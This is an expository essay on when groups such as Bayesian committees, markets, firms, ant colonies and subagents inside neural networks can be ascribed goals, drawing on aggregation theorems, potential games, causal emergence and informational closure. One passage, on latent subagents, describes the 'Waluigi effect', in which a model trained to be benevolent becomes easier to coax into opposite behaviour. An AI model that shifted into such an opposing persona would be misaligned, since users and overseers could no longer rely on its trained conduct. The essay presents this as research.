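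A group that adds up its members' utilities with equal weights would refuse the bet. The bet always ends with one owner and one loser, for a total of 10, while joint ownership is worth 12. The group would therefore refuse whatever it believed about the match, even though its members unanimously prefer to bet. It could accept the bet if it favored one member's utilities and adopted that member's beliefs. If it gave Dora a weight of 0.9 and adopted her beliefs, the bet would be worth 8.2 and joint ownership 6, but that comes close to letting Dora decide.

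Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that this is a general problem. Under a weak version of the Pareto principle, the only rules that turn members' expected-utility preferences into group preferences of the same kind are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's preferences. Under a strong version, no rule works unless the members share either their probabilities or their utilities. The proofs assume roughly that no member's beliefs or utilities are a weighted combination of the others', and Mongin notes that unexpected exceptions appear when this assumption fails. Some writers responded by giving up the Pareto principle and others by giving up expected utility for the group.

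Dora and Emil agree only because they disagree about both who will win and who should own the café. If they shared any probability p for the Reds, the bet would be worth 10p to Dora and 10(1 − p) to Emil, and these can't both exceed 6. Mongin (2016), in an essay first written in 1997, called such cases "spurious unanimity" and argued that a group has no duty to respect it. Such cases seem to count against the Pareto principle, but Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that a weaker version still implies a weighted sum. If unanimity binds the group only where members agree on the probabilities, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. Pivato and Tchouante, in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, apply a similar principle to events whose probabilities everybody nearly agrees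 on.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch kept the Pareto principle and in 2017 worked out what it implies for a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. As evidence comes in, the machine has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the evidence, instead of keeping the weights fixed. Suppose such a machine manages the café and starts with equal weights. When the Reds win, Dora's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Emil's by 0.1, so hers is now nine times his. Sole ownership for Dora scores 9 × 10 = 90, and joint ownership scores 9 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 60. The machine therefore gives her the café, as the bet would have done.

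An observer who watched the machine before and after the match would say that its goal had changed from serving both owners to serving mostly Dora, even though neither owner's goal had changed. A single unchanging utility function can describe the machine only if it depends on the match result, which neither owner cares about for its own sake. The group goal would then be to favour Dora if the Reds won and Emil if the Blues did.

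### Representative consumers

Economists often model an economy's millions of consumers as one "representative" consumer, who maximises a single utility function and buys what all of them together buy. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that economists should abandon this approach.

A single consumer whose choices match a group's total demand may not exist. Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel proved in the 1970s that almost none of the structure of individual demand carries over to total demand. Total demand varies continuously with prices, respects the overall budget and depends only on relative prices, but it can otherwise take nearly any form. People who each choose consistently may together buy x when they could have bought y, and later y when they could have bought x, which no single maximiser would do. Kirman and Karl-Josef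 Koch found that the problem remains even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv found that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on people's utility functions.

Even a representative who fits today's purchases may fail after a change in policy. Kirman discusses a model of the stock market in which regulators limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares, a limit that affects only some of them. The representative investor constructed for the market before the change differs from the one constructed for the market after it, so a forecast based on the earlier one is wrong. In the terms of causal abstraction, the representative is faithful only for interventions that do not alter the differences between investors.

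Even a representative consumer whose purchases match the group's total before and after every change can have preferences that conflict with those of every member. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed an example with two consumers in which both prefer situation b to situation a, but the representative prefers a to b. This is possible because the representative's preferences are fitted to total purchases, and the way total purchases respond to prices and incomes does not show how much each person gains. A government that used the representative to decide would choose a, which is worse for both consumers.

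Kirman also describes results that support the opposite conclusion. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which people's tastes are so spread out that total demand becomes well behaved, even if the individuals maximise nothing and only stay within their budgets. In the limit, as tastes become more spread out, total demand matches that of a single textbook consumer. The group can then be described as a goal-directed agent at the coarse level even if none of its members is one at the fine level.

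### Two firms and a goal that neither has

A group goal can predict behavior well even if nobody has that goal, as a small market shows. Two firms with no production costs choose outputs q₁ and q₂, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response to q₂ is 6 − q₂/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both firms respond optimally only when each produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, for the highest possible combined profit of 36. But either firm could then earn more by increasing its own output.

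Although the firms fail to maximise their joint profit, they do maximise something:

Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

| Outputs | Each firm's profit | Joint profit | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 |

Φ equals firm 1's profit plus terms that depend only on q₂, and it also equals firm 2's profit plus terms that depend only on q₁. So when one firm changes its output, Φ changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. If firm 1 moves from 3 to 4.5 while firm 2 stays at 3, firm 1's profit rises from 18 to 20.25 and Φ rises from 45 to 47.25, but joint profit falls from 36 to 33.75. If the firms keep taking turns, each move raises Φ until they reach 4 each.

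Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who named such games "potential games" in 1996, asked what the firms in a market like this are jointly trying to maximise, and said that they had no answer. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, had placed the question between two familiar cases, a monopolist, which maximises profit, and a perfectly competitive industry, which behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. Slade derived the conditions under which a few competing firms behave as if they were maximising a "fictitious" objective. In the present market, that objective, Φ, lies exactly halfway between the other two whenever the firms produce equal amounts, even though neither firm cares about the buyers. At 4 each, the joint profit is 32, the combined gain of firms and buyers is 64, and Φ is 48. Φ also has the defect that Jerison found in the representative consumer, since it is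 higher at 4 each than at 3 each although both firms prefer 3 each.

Slade also found that equilibria that don't maximise the fictitious objective are generically unstable. Φ has only one peak, so no such equilibrium arises here. Hi-Lo, where two partners can get stuck on the worse option, is also a potential game, but its potential, the shared payoff, has a second, lower peak.

To test whether Φ is a goal in the earlier sections' sense, we have to change the circumstances. Φ equals the firms' joint profit plus q₁q₂, so we can imagine a single decision maker who controls both outputs and always wants to maximise that sum.

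| Change | What the firms produce | What the single decision maker would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers will pay 3 more per unit | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Firm 1 has a cost of 3 per unit | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| The price falls twice as fast with output | 2 and 2 | About 1.7 each |
| Firm 1 commits to its output first | 6 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| The firms form a cartel | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The ascription exactly predicts the results of the first change in demand and the change in costs. The cost prediction is more impressive, because a decision maker interested only in joint profit would have closed firm 1 and produced 6 at firm 2.

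When the price becomes more sensitive to output, the prediction is wrong. We can repair it by adding 2q₁q₂ to the joint profit instead of q₁q₂. We can measure how fast the price falls as output rises without looking at what the firms do, so the repair isn't circular. But it makes the industry's goal depend on the buyers, although each firm still wants profit.

No such repair works for the last two changes, which alter how the firms decide. Demand and costs stay the same, so any formula built from them still predicts 4 each. A tax official forecasting the effect of a tax on output can treat the industry as one agent that maximises Φ, but a competition regulator judging a proposed merger cannot.

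The content of the group goal isn't unique either. For firms without costs, Monderer and Shapley gave another function, q₁ × q₂ × price, which also peaks when each firm produces 4. A move by one firm raises this function exactly when it raises Φ. The two functions can rank outcomes differently only when both firms move together. If both go from 3 to 5, Φ stays at 45 but the other function falls from 54 to 50. The other function works for any demand curve, but its formula doesn't work when the firms' unit costs differ. Φ works with any costs but requires a straight demand curve.

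### Agents as probability distributions

In all these cases, we knew who the members were and what they wanted. Neither is clear in a neural network that seems to have several competing tendencies. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) therefore represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. This comes from active inference, a theory on which agents act to make their predictions come true. An agent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.8 both expects and favours it, and its utility for any outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it.

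To combine agents P₁, P₂ and so on with weights β₁, β₂ and so on that sum to 1, Lee and colleagues use the logarithmic pool:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives the group's utility as the weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

A member benefits from joining if it expects more utility under the group's distribution than under its own. The difference is its welfare gap:

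Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

If two agents have distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) over two outcomes, pooling them with equal weights gives about (0.62, 0.38). This lowers both agents' expected utility, from −0.50 to −0.75 for the first and from −0.67 to −0.76 for the second.

Lee and colleagues show in Theorem 8 that two agents with different distributions over two outcomes can never both benefit from pooling, whatever the weights. An agent's welfare gap in this case simplifies to (p − x) × log(x/(1 − x)), where x is the agent's own probability for one of the outcomes and p is the pool's. So an agent gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the agent does. But the pool's probability always lies between those of its members. If they favour different outcomes, the pool gives each agent's favourite a lower probability than that agent does. If they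 favour the same outcome, the agent that favours it more strongly loses.

According to Theorem 9, all members can gain expected utility from pooling when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose one agent has the distribution (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and the other has (0.9, 0.02, 0.08). They agree on the first outcome, which matters most to both, and disagree about the other two. Pooling with equal weights gives about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), and each agent's expected utility rises by about 0.016. The pool shifts probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they agree on.

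Theorem 10 rules out the simpler method of averaging the members' probabilities. The averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the members' distributions typically are, and it differs from each of them. Both effects lower expected utility, so the weighted sum of the welfare gaps is negative unless all members are identical. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to random dictatorship.

#### Splitting a member

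Lee and colleagues also consider the case where a member is itself a group. Suppose we replace one agent with subagents whose pool is that agent's distribution and whose weights add up to that agent's weight. According to their Lemma 13, the overall pool stays the same. This follows from the formula, because raising a product of powers to another power only multiplies the exponents. So describing the group at either level gives the same distribution.

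However, an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses (Theorem 14). The agent (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) from the last example can be split into two equally weighted subagents, roughly (0.849, 0.075, 0.075) and (0.914, 0.081, 0.005), whose pool is the original agent. The second subagent is strongly averse to the third outcome and gives it only 0.005, while the group gives it 0.041. Joining the group lowers this subagent's expected utility by about 0.09, although the agent it belongs to gains. Similarly, a trade union can benefit from a deal that leaves some of its members worse off.

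The subagents in this example are also somewhat arbitrary. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. We therefore can't tell from a network's output distribution which members it has, or whether they are content. Lee and colleagues accept this and say their subagents need not correspond to any identifiable part of a real network.

A group can also stay stable overall while its members change considerably. Lee and colleagues model the "Waluigi effect", in which a language model trained to behave well becomes easier to coax into the opposite behaviour. Suppose we give more weight to a benevolent persona while keeping the overall distribution close to what it was. If no component that agrees with this persona loses weight, a component that opposes it must gain weight, even though the system barely changes at the coarse level.

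#### Is log-probability a utility?

All these results except Lemma 13 and the free choice of subagents depend on the premise that an agent's utility is the logarithm of its probability. Lee and colleagues justify this premise by how networks learn. Training a language model mostly means maximising the log-probability it assigns to the text in its training data.

But in training, the text is fixed and the model adjusts its probabilities to fit. The welfare gap uses the same formula, but it holds the agent's probabilities fixed and compares how well different outcomes suit them. If a weather forecaster's pay depends on the log-probability she gave to the actual weather, she has a reason to forecast well. Once she has forecast rain with probability 0.8, she will also be glad of rain, but only because of her forecast, so we couldn't infer that she likes rain.

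The premise also fails to separate what an agent wants from what it can achieve. The mouse on the ice gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If we treat that as a measure of its preferences, the utility of getting the cheese exceeds that of not getting it by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the floor becomes more slippery, so that the mouse goes where it intends only 60 per cent of the time, it gets the cheese with probability 0.58, and the difference in utility falls to 0.32, even though the mouse wants the cheese as much as before. This objection has less force for a language model choosing its next word, because nothing comes between the choice and the outcome.

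Theorem 8 also depends on the group picking outcomes at random according to its distribution. If two agents have distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), a group that always chose the first outcome would raise the first agent's expected utility from −0.50 to −0.22 and the second's from −0.67 to −0.51. Harsanyi's group would choose that way, because it picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem therefore applies to groups that sample, as language models usually do, and is not a general limit on cooperation over two options.

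### Colonies as agents

Biologists have long disagreed about whether an ant colony or a herd can have a purpose of its own. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen proposed an exact test. They treat the group as an agent, its physical form and behaviour as its strategy, and its expected reproductive success as its utility function, though they call this choice of utility function "largely arbitrary". The group counts as a maximising agent if natural selection works as this description implies.

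For example, the description can fail when each animal has 4 offspring, plus 2 for each helper in its group, minus 3 if it is a helper itself.

| Group | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Offspring of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 helpers, 1 non-helper | 7 | 10 | 31 |
| 1 helper, 3 non-helpers | 3 | 6 | 21 |

The group with more helpers has more offspring, and a group of four helpers would have the most, with 36. But helpers have 24 offspring in total and non-helpers have 28, so the share of helpers drops from 50 to 46 per cent. Someone who thought of groups as maximising their reproductive success would wrongly expect helping to spread. George Price's equation separates the effect of competition between groups, which raises the share of helpers by about 5 percentage points, from that of competition within groups, which lowers it by about 9.

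Gardner and Grafen compare the two descriptions through six correspondences. If every group does as well as possible, no gene should be expected to change in frequency, and no rare variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall equally short, again no change should be expected, but some variant should be able to spread. If groups differ, a gene's change in frequency should depend on how strongly it is associated with the groups' success. If no gene is expected to change in frequency and no variant could spread, every group should be doing as well as possible.

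All six correspondences hold when the members of each group are genetically identical, because selection then cannot favor one member over another within a group. None is guaranteed when members differ genetically and compete. In an intermediate case, members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success, perhaps because they police each other, as honeybee workers do. Four of the correspondences hold in this case. The other two fail because a better kind of group may need a particular mixture of members, and a rare variant may not end up in a group with that mixture.

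This last failure depends on which interventions we permit. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, introduce new variants as whole groups, as if a colony had migrated from elsewhere, and suggest that this might restore the missing correspondences. Their paper is about colonies with one queen and sterile workers, where they find that all six correspondences hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. Where workers' genes matter, the queen has to be at least slightly related to the workers, or selection can't act on those genes. If workers can lay eggs, or if there are several queens, competition within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Colonies that meet the strict conditions are rare and known only among some stingless bees and ants.

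Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, replied to Gardner and Grafen that whether clonal groups count as group agents depends on what "no scope for selection" means. If it means that no gene now in the population would change in frequency, clonal groups are the best case of a group agent. If it also covers genes that might have been present, clonality isn't enough, because members of a clone may still have unequal reproductive success, for instance if some get more help than others. On this second reading, equal reproductive success among all members of a group is both necessary and sufficient for the correspondences.

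Okasha and Paternotte also worry that the correspondences can hold for the wrong reason. The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. Some aphids live in clones but do nothing together. If one clone leaves more offspring than another, that is because its members are individually better at reproducing, yet the correspondences can all hold. Statistics from the existing population can't reveal this, since members of a clone don't differ genetically. Okasha and Paternotte therefore propose a thought experiment in which we change the genes of one aphid. If its number of offspring then depends on its own genes, regardless of its companions' genes, the clone's success was only the sum of individual successes. In a group with effective policing, the altered member would do exactly as well as the others, because no member can do better except by helping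 the group do better.

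## What causal emergence says about the level at which goals appear

For any group, as for Okasha and Paternotte's aphids, we can ask whether changing one member or changing the whole makes a bigger difference to what happens next. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) proposed comparing levels by measuring the strength of causal relations in fine and coarser descriptions of the same system. They used the term causal emergence for cases where a coarse description has stronger causal relations than the fine one, and found systems where this happens. Causal emergence involves no new physics, because the fine description completely determines the coarse one. Hoel later used the idea to argue that agents and their purposes appear only at coarse levels.

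(The name is ambiguous. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, use it for a different quantity, which compares how well a feature of the whole predicts its own future with what the separate parts predict about it.)

### Effective information

The measure in the 2013 paper is effective information, or EI. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what follows:

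EI = (1/n) × sum over states s of D(what follows s ‖ what follows on average)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the first gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and the second gives it qᵢ, D is the sum of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). EI is therefore the information that a cause carries about its effect when the experimenter sets all causes equally often. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) gives the example of a switch with an EI of 1 bit, which turns a lamp on or off. A dimmer with 256 positions, each with its own brightness, has 8 bits. Noise lowers EI, and so does degeneracy, Hoel's term for several causes leading to the same effect.

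Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and it never leaves state 4. If the experimenter puts the system in each state a quarter of the time, each state is also the next state a quarter of the time. After state 4, the next state is certain to be 4, so D is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. After states 1, 2 and 3, D is log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) = 0.415 bits. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits.

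We can merge states 1 to 3 into a coarse state A and call state 4 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, EI is 1 bit. The merger raises EI by 0.19 bits even though it discards detail. With more states in the random group, the fine-grained EI falls towards zero while the coarse-grained EI stays at 1 bit.

Hoel explains this by analogy with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a line mixes up three of a sender's four signals, the sender should treat those three as one signal. Similarly, a coarse description is a code that makes good use of a noisy system. The gain can also occur without noise. In Hoel's example of a network of six logic gates, many states lead to the same next state, and grouping them raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

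### Where the gain comes from

Hoel defines setting a merged state as setting each of its fine states equally often. An experimenter who sets A half of the time therefore sets states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and state 4 half of the time. In the fine calculation, she set each of them a quarter of the time. So the figures of 0.81 bits and 1 bit come from different experiments. We can also compute the information at both levels for the same experiment:

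| How often the experimenter sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information at the fine level | Information at the coarse level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The fine and coarse levels tie in both rows. The gain appears only if we compare the fine level in the first row with the coarse level in the second.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, where he called the gain "a normalization issue". If the interventions match, the fine state always predicts the future at least as well as the coarse state, because the fine state determines the coarse one.

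Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism rested on a misunderstanding. He has since defended equal weights at every level, arguing that if coarse interventions had to inherit their weights from the fine level, we would have to consider how many atoms are in a light switch and a bulb to find out how strongly the switch controls the bulb. That is a good reason to flip the switch on and off equally often. But an experimenter at the fine level can do the same, as in the second row of the table, and learn just as much. So the example supports a choice of experiment but does not establish that the coarse level has more causal power.

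### Mergers that hide a difference

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that maximising effective information (EI) can merge states with different effects, and one of their examples has three states.

| Present state | Chance of state 1 next | Chance of state 2 next | Chance of state 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fine description has 0.6787 bits of effective information. Merging states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.6788, so the merged description is better by Hoel's criterion. But state 1 leads to state 3 twice as often as state 2 does. Setting the merged state is therefore ambiguous, like raising total cholesterol, because the effect depends on which component changes. The coarse model gives a 0.15 chance of moving from the merged state to state 3, which is correct only if someone sets states 1 and 2 equally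 often.

Eberhardt and Lee see no reason in the system itself for weighting its states equally. When somebody sets a thermostat to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, Hoel's definition gives equal weight to every arrangement of the gas with that mean temperature, including very uneven ones that no heater would produce. They add that a system may never receive the inputs that would make its coarse causal relations strong, just as an inexperienced sender may not use the best code for a communication line. In their view, Hoel's theory describes potential emergence, and whether that emergence actually occurs is an empirical question.

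They add that if the first row of the table were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, EI would no longer favour the merger. This problem is more serious than they suggest. States 1 and 2 would then both lead to state 3 with probability 0.1, so the chain would be lumpable and the coarse model would make no errors. Yet the merger would lower EI from 0.761 bits to 0.758. Maximising EI would therefore reject this error-free merger, although it accepts the merger for the original table, where the coarse model makes wrong predictions.

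Whether a merged description has the higher EI can also depend on how often we measure the system. In another of their examples, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half of the time. Merging them raises EI if we look one step ahead but lowers it, from 0.052 to 0.049 bits, if we look two steps ahead. The merged description predicts correctly in both cases, even though it has the higher EI only in the first.

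Eberhardt and Lee prefer to merge causes only where the differences between them don't matter to the effect in question. Predicting exactly where a football will enter the goal requires a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper deciding only whether to dive left or right can use a very coarse one. On this view, the right level for describing a cause depends on how finely we describe its effect, and no single level is best for the whole system.

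### The revised theory

Hoel (2025), *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory in response to criticism of this kind, and Hoel (2026), *Quantifying emergent complexity*, is the published version. The new score is EI divided by log₂ n, the maximum EI for a description with n states, so it runs from 0 to 1. Hoel also starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps, and rejects a coarse description if its predictions ever differ from those of the fine one. He then follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and credits each level on the way with any increase in the score, rather than picking a single winning level.

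These changes work well on the three-state examples. The ambiguous merger fails the consistency test, while the harmless one passes and raises the score from 0.48 to 0.76. In the example with two time scales, merging now raises the score whether we look one step ahead or two.

The gain also no longer depends on using different interventions at different levels. With the matched interventions in the second row of the earlier table, both levels of the four-state system carry 1 bit. That is half of the 2 bits the fine description could carry, so it scores 0.5, and all the coarse description could carry, so it scores 1. Hoel regards this robustness as a major advantage. *Consilience in Causation* also finds gains at coarse levels with more than a dozen measures of causation, of which EI was the most conservative.

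But in this example the gain comes entirely from the division. Suppose a switch perfectly controls a lamp, and we also record a coin tossed every second. If we set the four combinations of lamp and coin equally often, they carry 1 bit about what follows, out of a possible 2, and score 0.5. If we stop recording the coin, the score rises to 1. By this measure, ignoring an irrelevant coin produces as much causal emergence as the merger in the four-state system. The score is a sensible guide to how much of a description's detail is causally relevant, which helps in choosing a description. But a rise in the score doesn't show that the switch gained a power when we stopped recording the coin. Hoel accepts that the coarse level is reducible to the fine one, but maintains that its gain in the score is not.

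Crediting several levels matters more for goals. Even a system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings, and *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares each with all the finer groupings beneath it. One of the paper's systems has five states: one that the system leaves and never returns to, two that it alternates between, and two that it never leaves. Five groupings raise the score, and grouping the states into these three kinds contributes the most. Under the 2013 theory, someone who found strong causal relations at the level of a firm would have had to deny that its departments were the right level, whereas the revised theory allows both levels to contribute.

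### From strong causes to goals

Hoel applied the original theory to agents in the essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* (2017). He argued that agents, with their intentions and goal-oriented behaviour, causally emerge from the underlying physics, and that describing an agent atom by atom "will always be a failure of causal model fitting". Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes him as saying that causal emergence is "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real".

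Hoel told readers that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, but that he didn't think purposive behaviour could occur without causal emergence. He said purpose also involves those of a brain's causal relations that run through the world outside it. Examining the brain alone wouldn't reveal these relations, but comparing a brain in a body with a brain in a vat would. Hoel called them teleological, or at least apparently so. Like the apparent goal of Samengo's gas, they depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

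The first half of Hoel's answer is clearly right. The four-state system shows causal emergence but has no goals. EI also can't identify a goal where there is one, because it measures only how distinct the effects of different causes are and doesn't take utility into account. Suppose a mouse can see cheese on its left or right. If the mouse always runs towards the cheese, the cheese's position carries 1 bit about which way the mouse runs. The figure is the same if the mouse always runs away from the cheese, and it would be the same for a weathervane that turned left or right with the wind.

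The second half is harder to accept. Consider a heating and cooling system that brings a room to 20 degrees within an hour, whatever its starting temperature. The temperature now then carries no information about the temperature in an hour. EI is zero however finely we divide the scale, so a coarse description can't improve on a fine one. Hoel describes high degeneracy as a mark of attractor dynamics, and an attractor is what Samengo and Butterfield look for in a goal. On their accounts this room is an excellent case of goal-directedness, even though it has the lowest possible EI.

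A defender of Hoel could treat the thermostat's dial as the cause instead. The dial has a high EI because the temperature an hour later follows its setting exactly. But we would have found the goal by already knowing which variable to change. The high EI alone doesn't show that the dial sets a goal, since a volume knob also has a high EI. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues are more informative because they change how actions affect outcomes and check whether the policy adapts.

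Systems without noise or degeneracy raise another difficulty. If every fine state leads to a single next state that no other state leads to, the fine description already has a score of 1, and no coarse description can improve on it. In principle, engineers could build a chess computer entirely out of such reversible steps. If purposive behaviour requires causal emergence, this computer could not be trying to win, although it might play exactly like one that was. Hoel answers that only a model of the whole universe could be free of uncertainty, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. In any smaller model, the surroundings supply some noise. But then whether the computer has a purpose would depend on how much of its surroundings the modeller leaves out, which seems irrelevant to whether it is trying to win.

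### Two creatures with the same goal

Another approach is to identify a causal unit first and then consider its goals. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, studied simulated creatures that live in a small grid world where blocks fall one at a time. A creature can move left or right, and its fitness is the number of small blocks it catches plus the number of large blocks it avoids. Its brain is a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four in between. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced creatures that made no mistakes.

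Describing all these creatures as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones would predict their success perfectly, but their brains differ. In seven of the 13, signals run only forwards, from the sensors to the motors, while in the other six some elements also feed back to one another.

Albantakis applies Tononi's integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Integrated information measures how much a set of elements constrains itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. It is zero in a brain whose signals only run forwards, because at least one part isn't influenced by the rest, and any boundary around such a brain is an outside observer's choice. In the second creature Albantakis examines, two inner elements constrain each other and form a unit with its own boundary. She concludes that we can't infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed, and that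 to find out whether a goal means anything to a system, we should study what the system is rather than what it does. She thinks even the integrated creature is still a long way from having goals of its own.

Dennett would disagree, since the same ascription predicts both creatures' behavior equally well. They disagree partly because Albantakis wants to know whether the goal matters to the creature, while someone who only has to predict where it will move can ignore its wiring. She also grants that a network without feedback could in principle do any task, given enough elements and time. But feedback had a practical advantage in harder environments, where creatures with limited resources evolved more integrated brains.

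In integrated information theory, a set of elements counts as a unit only if its integrated information is higher than that of every smaller or larger set that overlaps with it. A firm overlaps with each of its employees, so the firm and an employee cannot both be units. Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), extends this idea to levels of detail and shows that integrated information can be highest at a coarse level. If only units in this sense could have goals, a group could acquire goals only if its members lost theirs, and by definition no ascription of goals could hold at both levels. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary cases, such as a couple who want to be together and who each also want things for themselves. Such cases are a reason to separate the question of what has goals from the question of what is a causal unit.

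### When the coarse level predicts itself

A more modest idea is that a coarse level can be self-sufficient without being stronger than the finer one. *Agency in Physics* (2020) takes this view of moral values. On this view, two people can't differ in their values without some difference in their microphysics, perhaps in their synapses. But if someone's values are enough to account for what she does, they are ordinary coarse variables in a causally closed coarse account.

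Rosas, Geiger and colleagues made a related idea precise in *Software in the Natural World* (2024). A coarse description is informationally closed if the fine level adds nothing to the prediction of the coarse one:

I(coarse future ; fine past | coarse past) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that the system's detailed history adds about its coarse future for someone who already knows its coarse history. Software is the model case, because a programmer can predict what a program will do next from the program's state, and measuring the voltages in the computer's circuits wouldn't improve the prediction.

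Every lumpable chain is closed in this sense, but closure is a weaker condition because the coarse history can supply details missing from the coarse present. Suppose a shop sells one loaf a day and restocks to three whenever it has sold out. Knowing only that the shop has bread today is not enough to predict whether it will have bread tomorrow. But someone who also knows on which earlier days it had bread can count the days since the last restock and predict perfectly.

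We can also measure how far a description is from closure. In Eberhardt and Lee's first example, suppose the coarse history leaves states 1 and 2 equally likely. Learning which state the system is in then adds only 0.014 bits of information about the next coarse state, so the merger is slightly ambiguous. Most of the difference between the two rows concerns moves between states 1 and 2, which the coarse description doesn't record.

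Hoel objects that closure only identifies valid summaries and doesn't measure what they contribute. Merging all states into one, for example, gives a closed description with nothing to predict. This is a fair point about causal strength, but closure is the right test for whether a group's behaviour can be forecast without tracking its members, because that question is about validity.

The two-firm market from the previous section shows how much we can learn about a group goal from closure. Each firm's best response is 6 minus half of the other's output. Suppose both firms adjust simultaneously each month. If their total output is Q this month, it will be 12 − Q/2 next month, however they divide it between them. If each produces 3, both move to 4.5. If one produces 6 and the other nothing, they move to 6 and 3. In both cases the total goes from 6 to 9, then to 7.5, then to 8.25, and eventually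 settles at 8. Total output is informationally closed, so an observer who knows it can't predict future totals any better by learning what each firm produces.

This discovery would be valuable to a price forecaster. She could ignore the individual firms, because next month's total would be the same if one firm took over part of the other's sales. But closure doesn't show that the industry has a goal, since the rule Q → 12 − Q/2 could equally describe a spring coming to rest. Closure also doesn't determine what a goal would be. Many utility functions peak at 8, whereas the firms' joint profit peaks at 6.

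Closure also gives little information about what happens when somebody changes the members' decision rules. If the firms form a cartel and each produces 3, the total stays at 6. It is closed again, but under a new rule that a forecaster could not have worked out from past totals. The forecaster would have needed to know the firms' own profits and their ability to make agreements, both of which the coarse description leaves out. To support a claim about a group goal, closure would have to hold under every intervention that the claim covers, and the rule for the total would have to change as one would expect from a group with that goal.

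A failure of closure, where fine-level detail improves predictions at the coarse level, doesn't refute the claim that a system has a goal. Dennett imagines a chess computer built from gliders in the Game of Life. Somebody who computed every cell could foresee a blunder that someone reasoning only about good moves would miss, but "it is trying to win" may still be the best explanation of most of the computer's moves.

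## What natural latents add

Closure tests a coarse description that somebody has already chosen, but people who study the same group often choose different ones. A biologist might describe a fishing community by the age structure of the fish, while a bank might describe it by how well boat owners repay their loans. If both ascribe a goal to the community in their own terms, we need to know whether the two goals are about the same thing.

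### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed that observers will mostly end up with the same coarse variables. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only the gear's angle. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
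- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The first two are empirical. Wentworth hoped to support the third partly with theorems, though experiments would have to show which theorems were worth proving.

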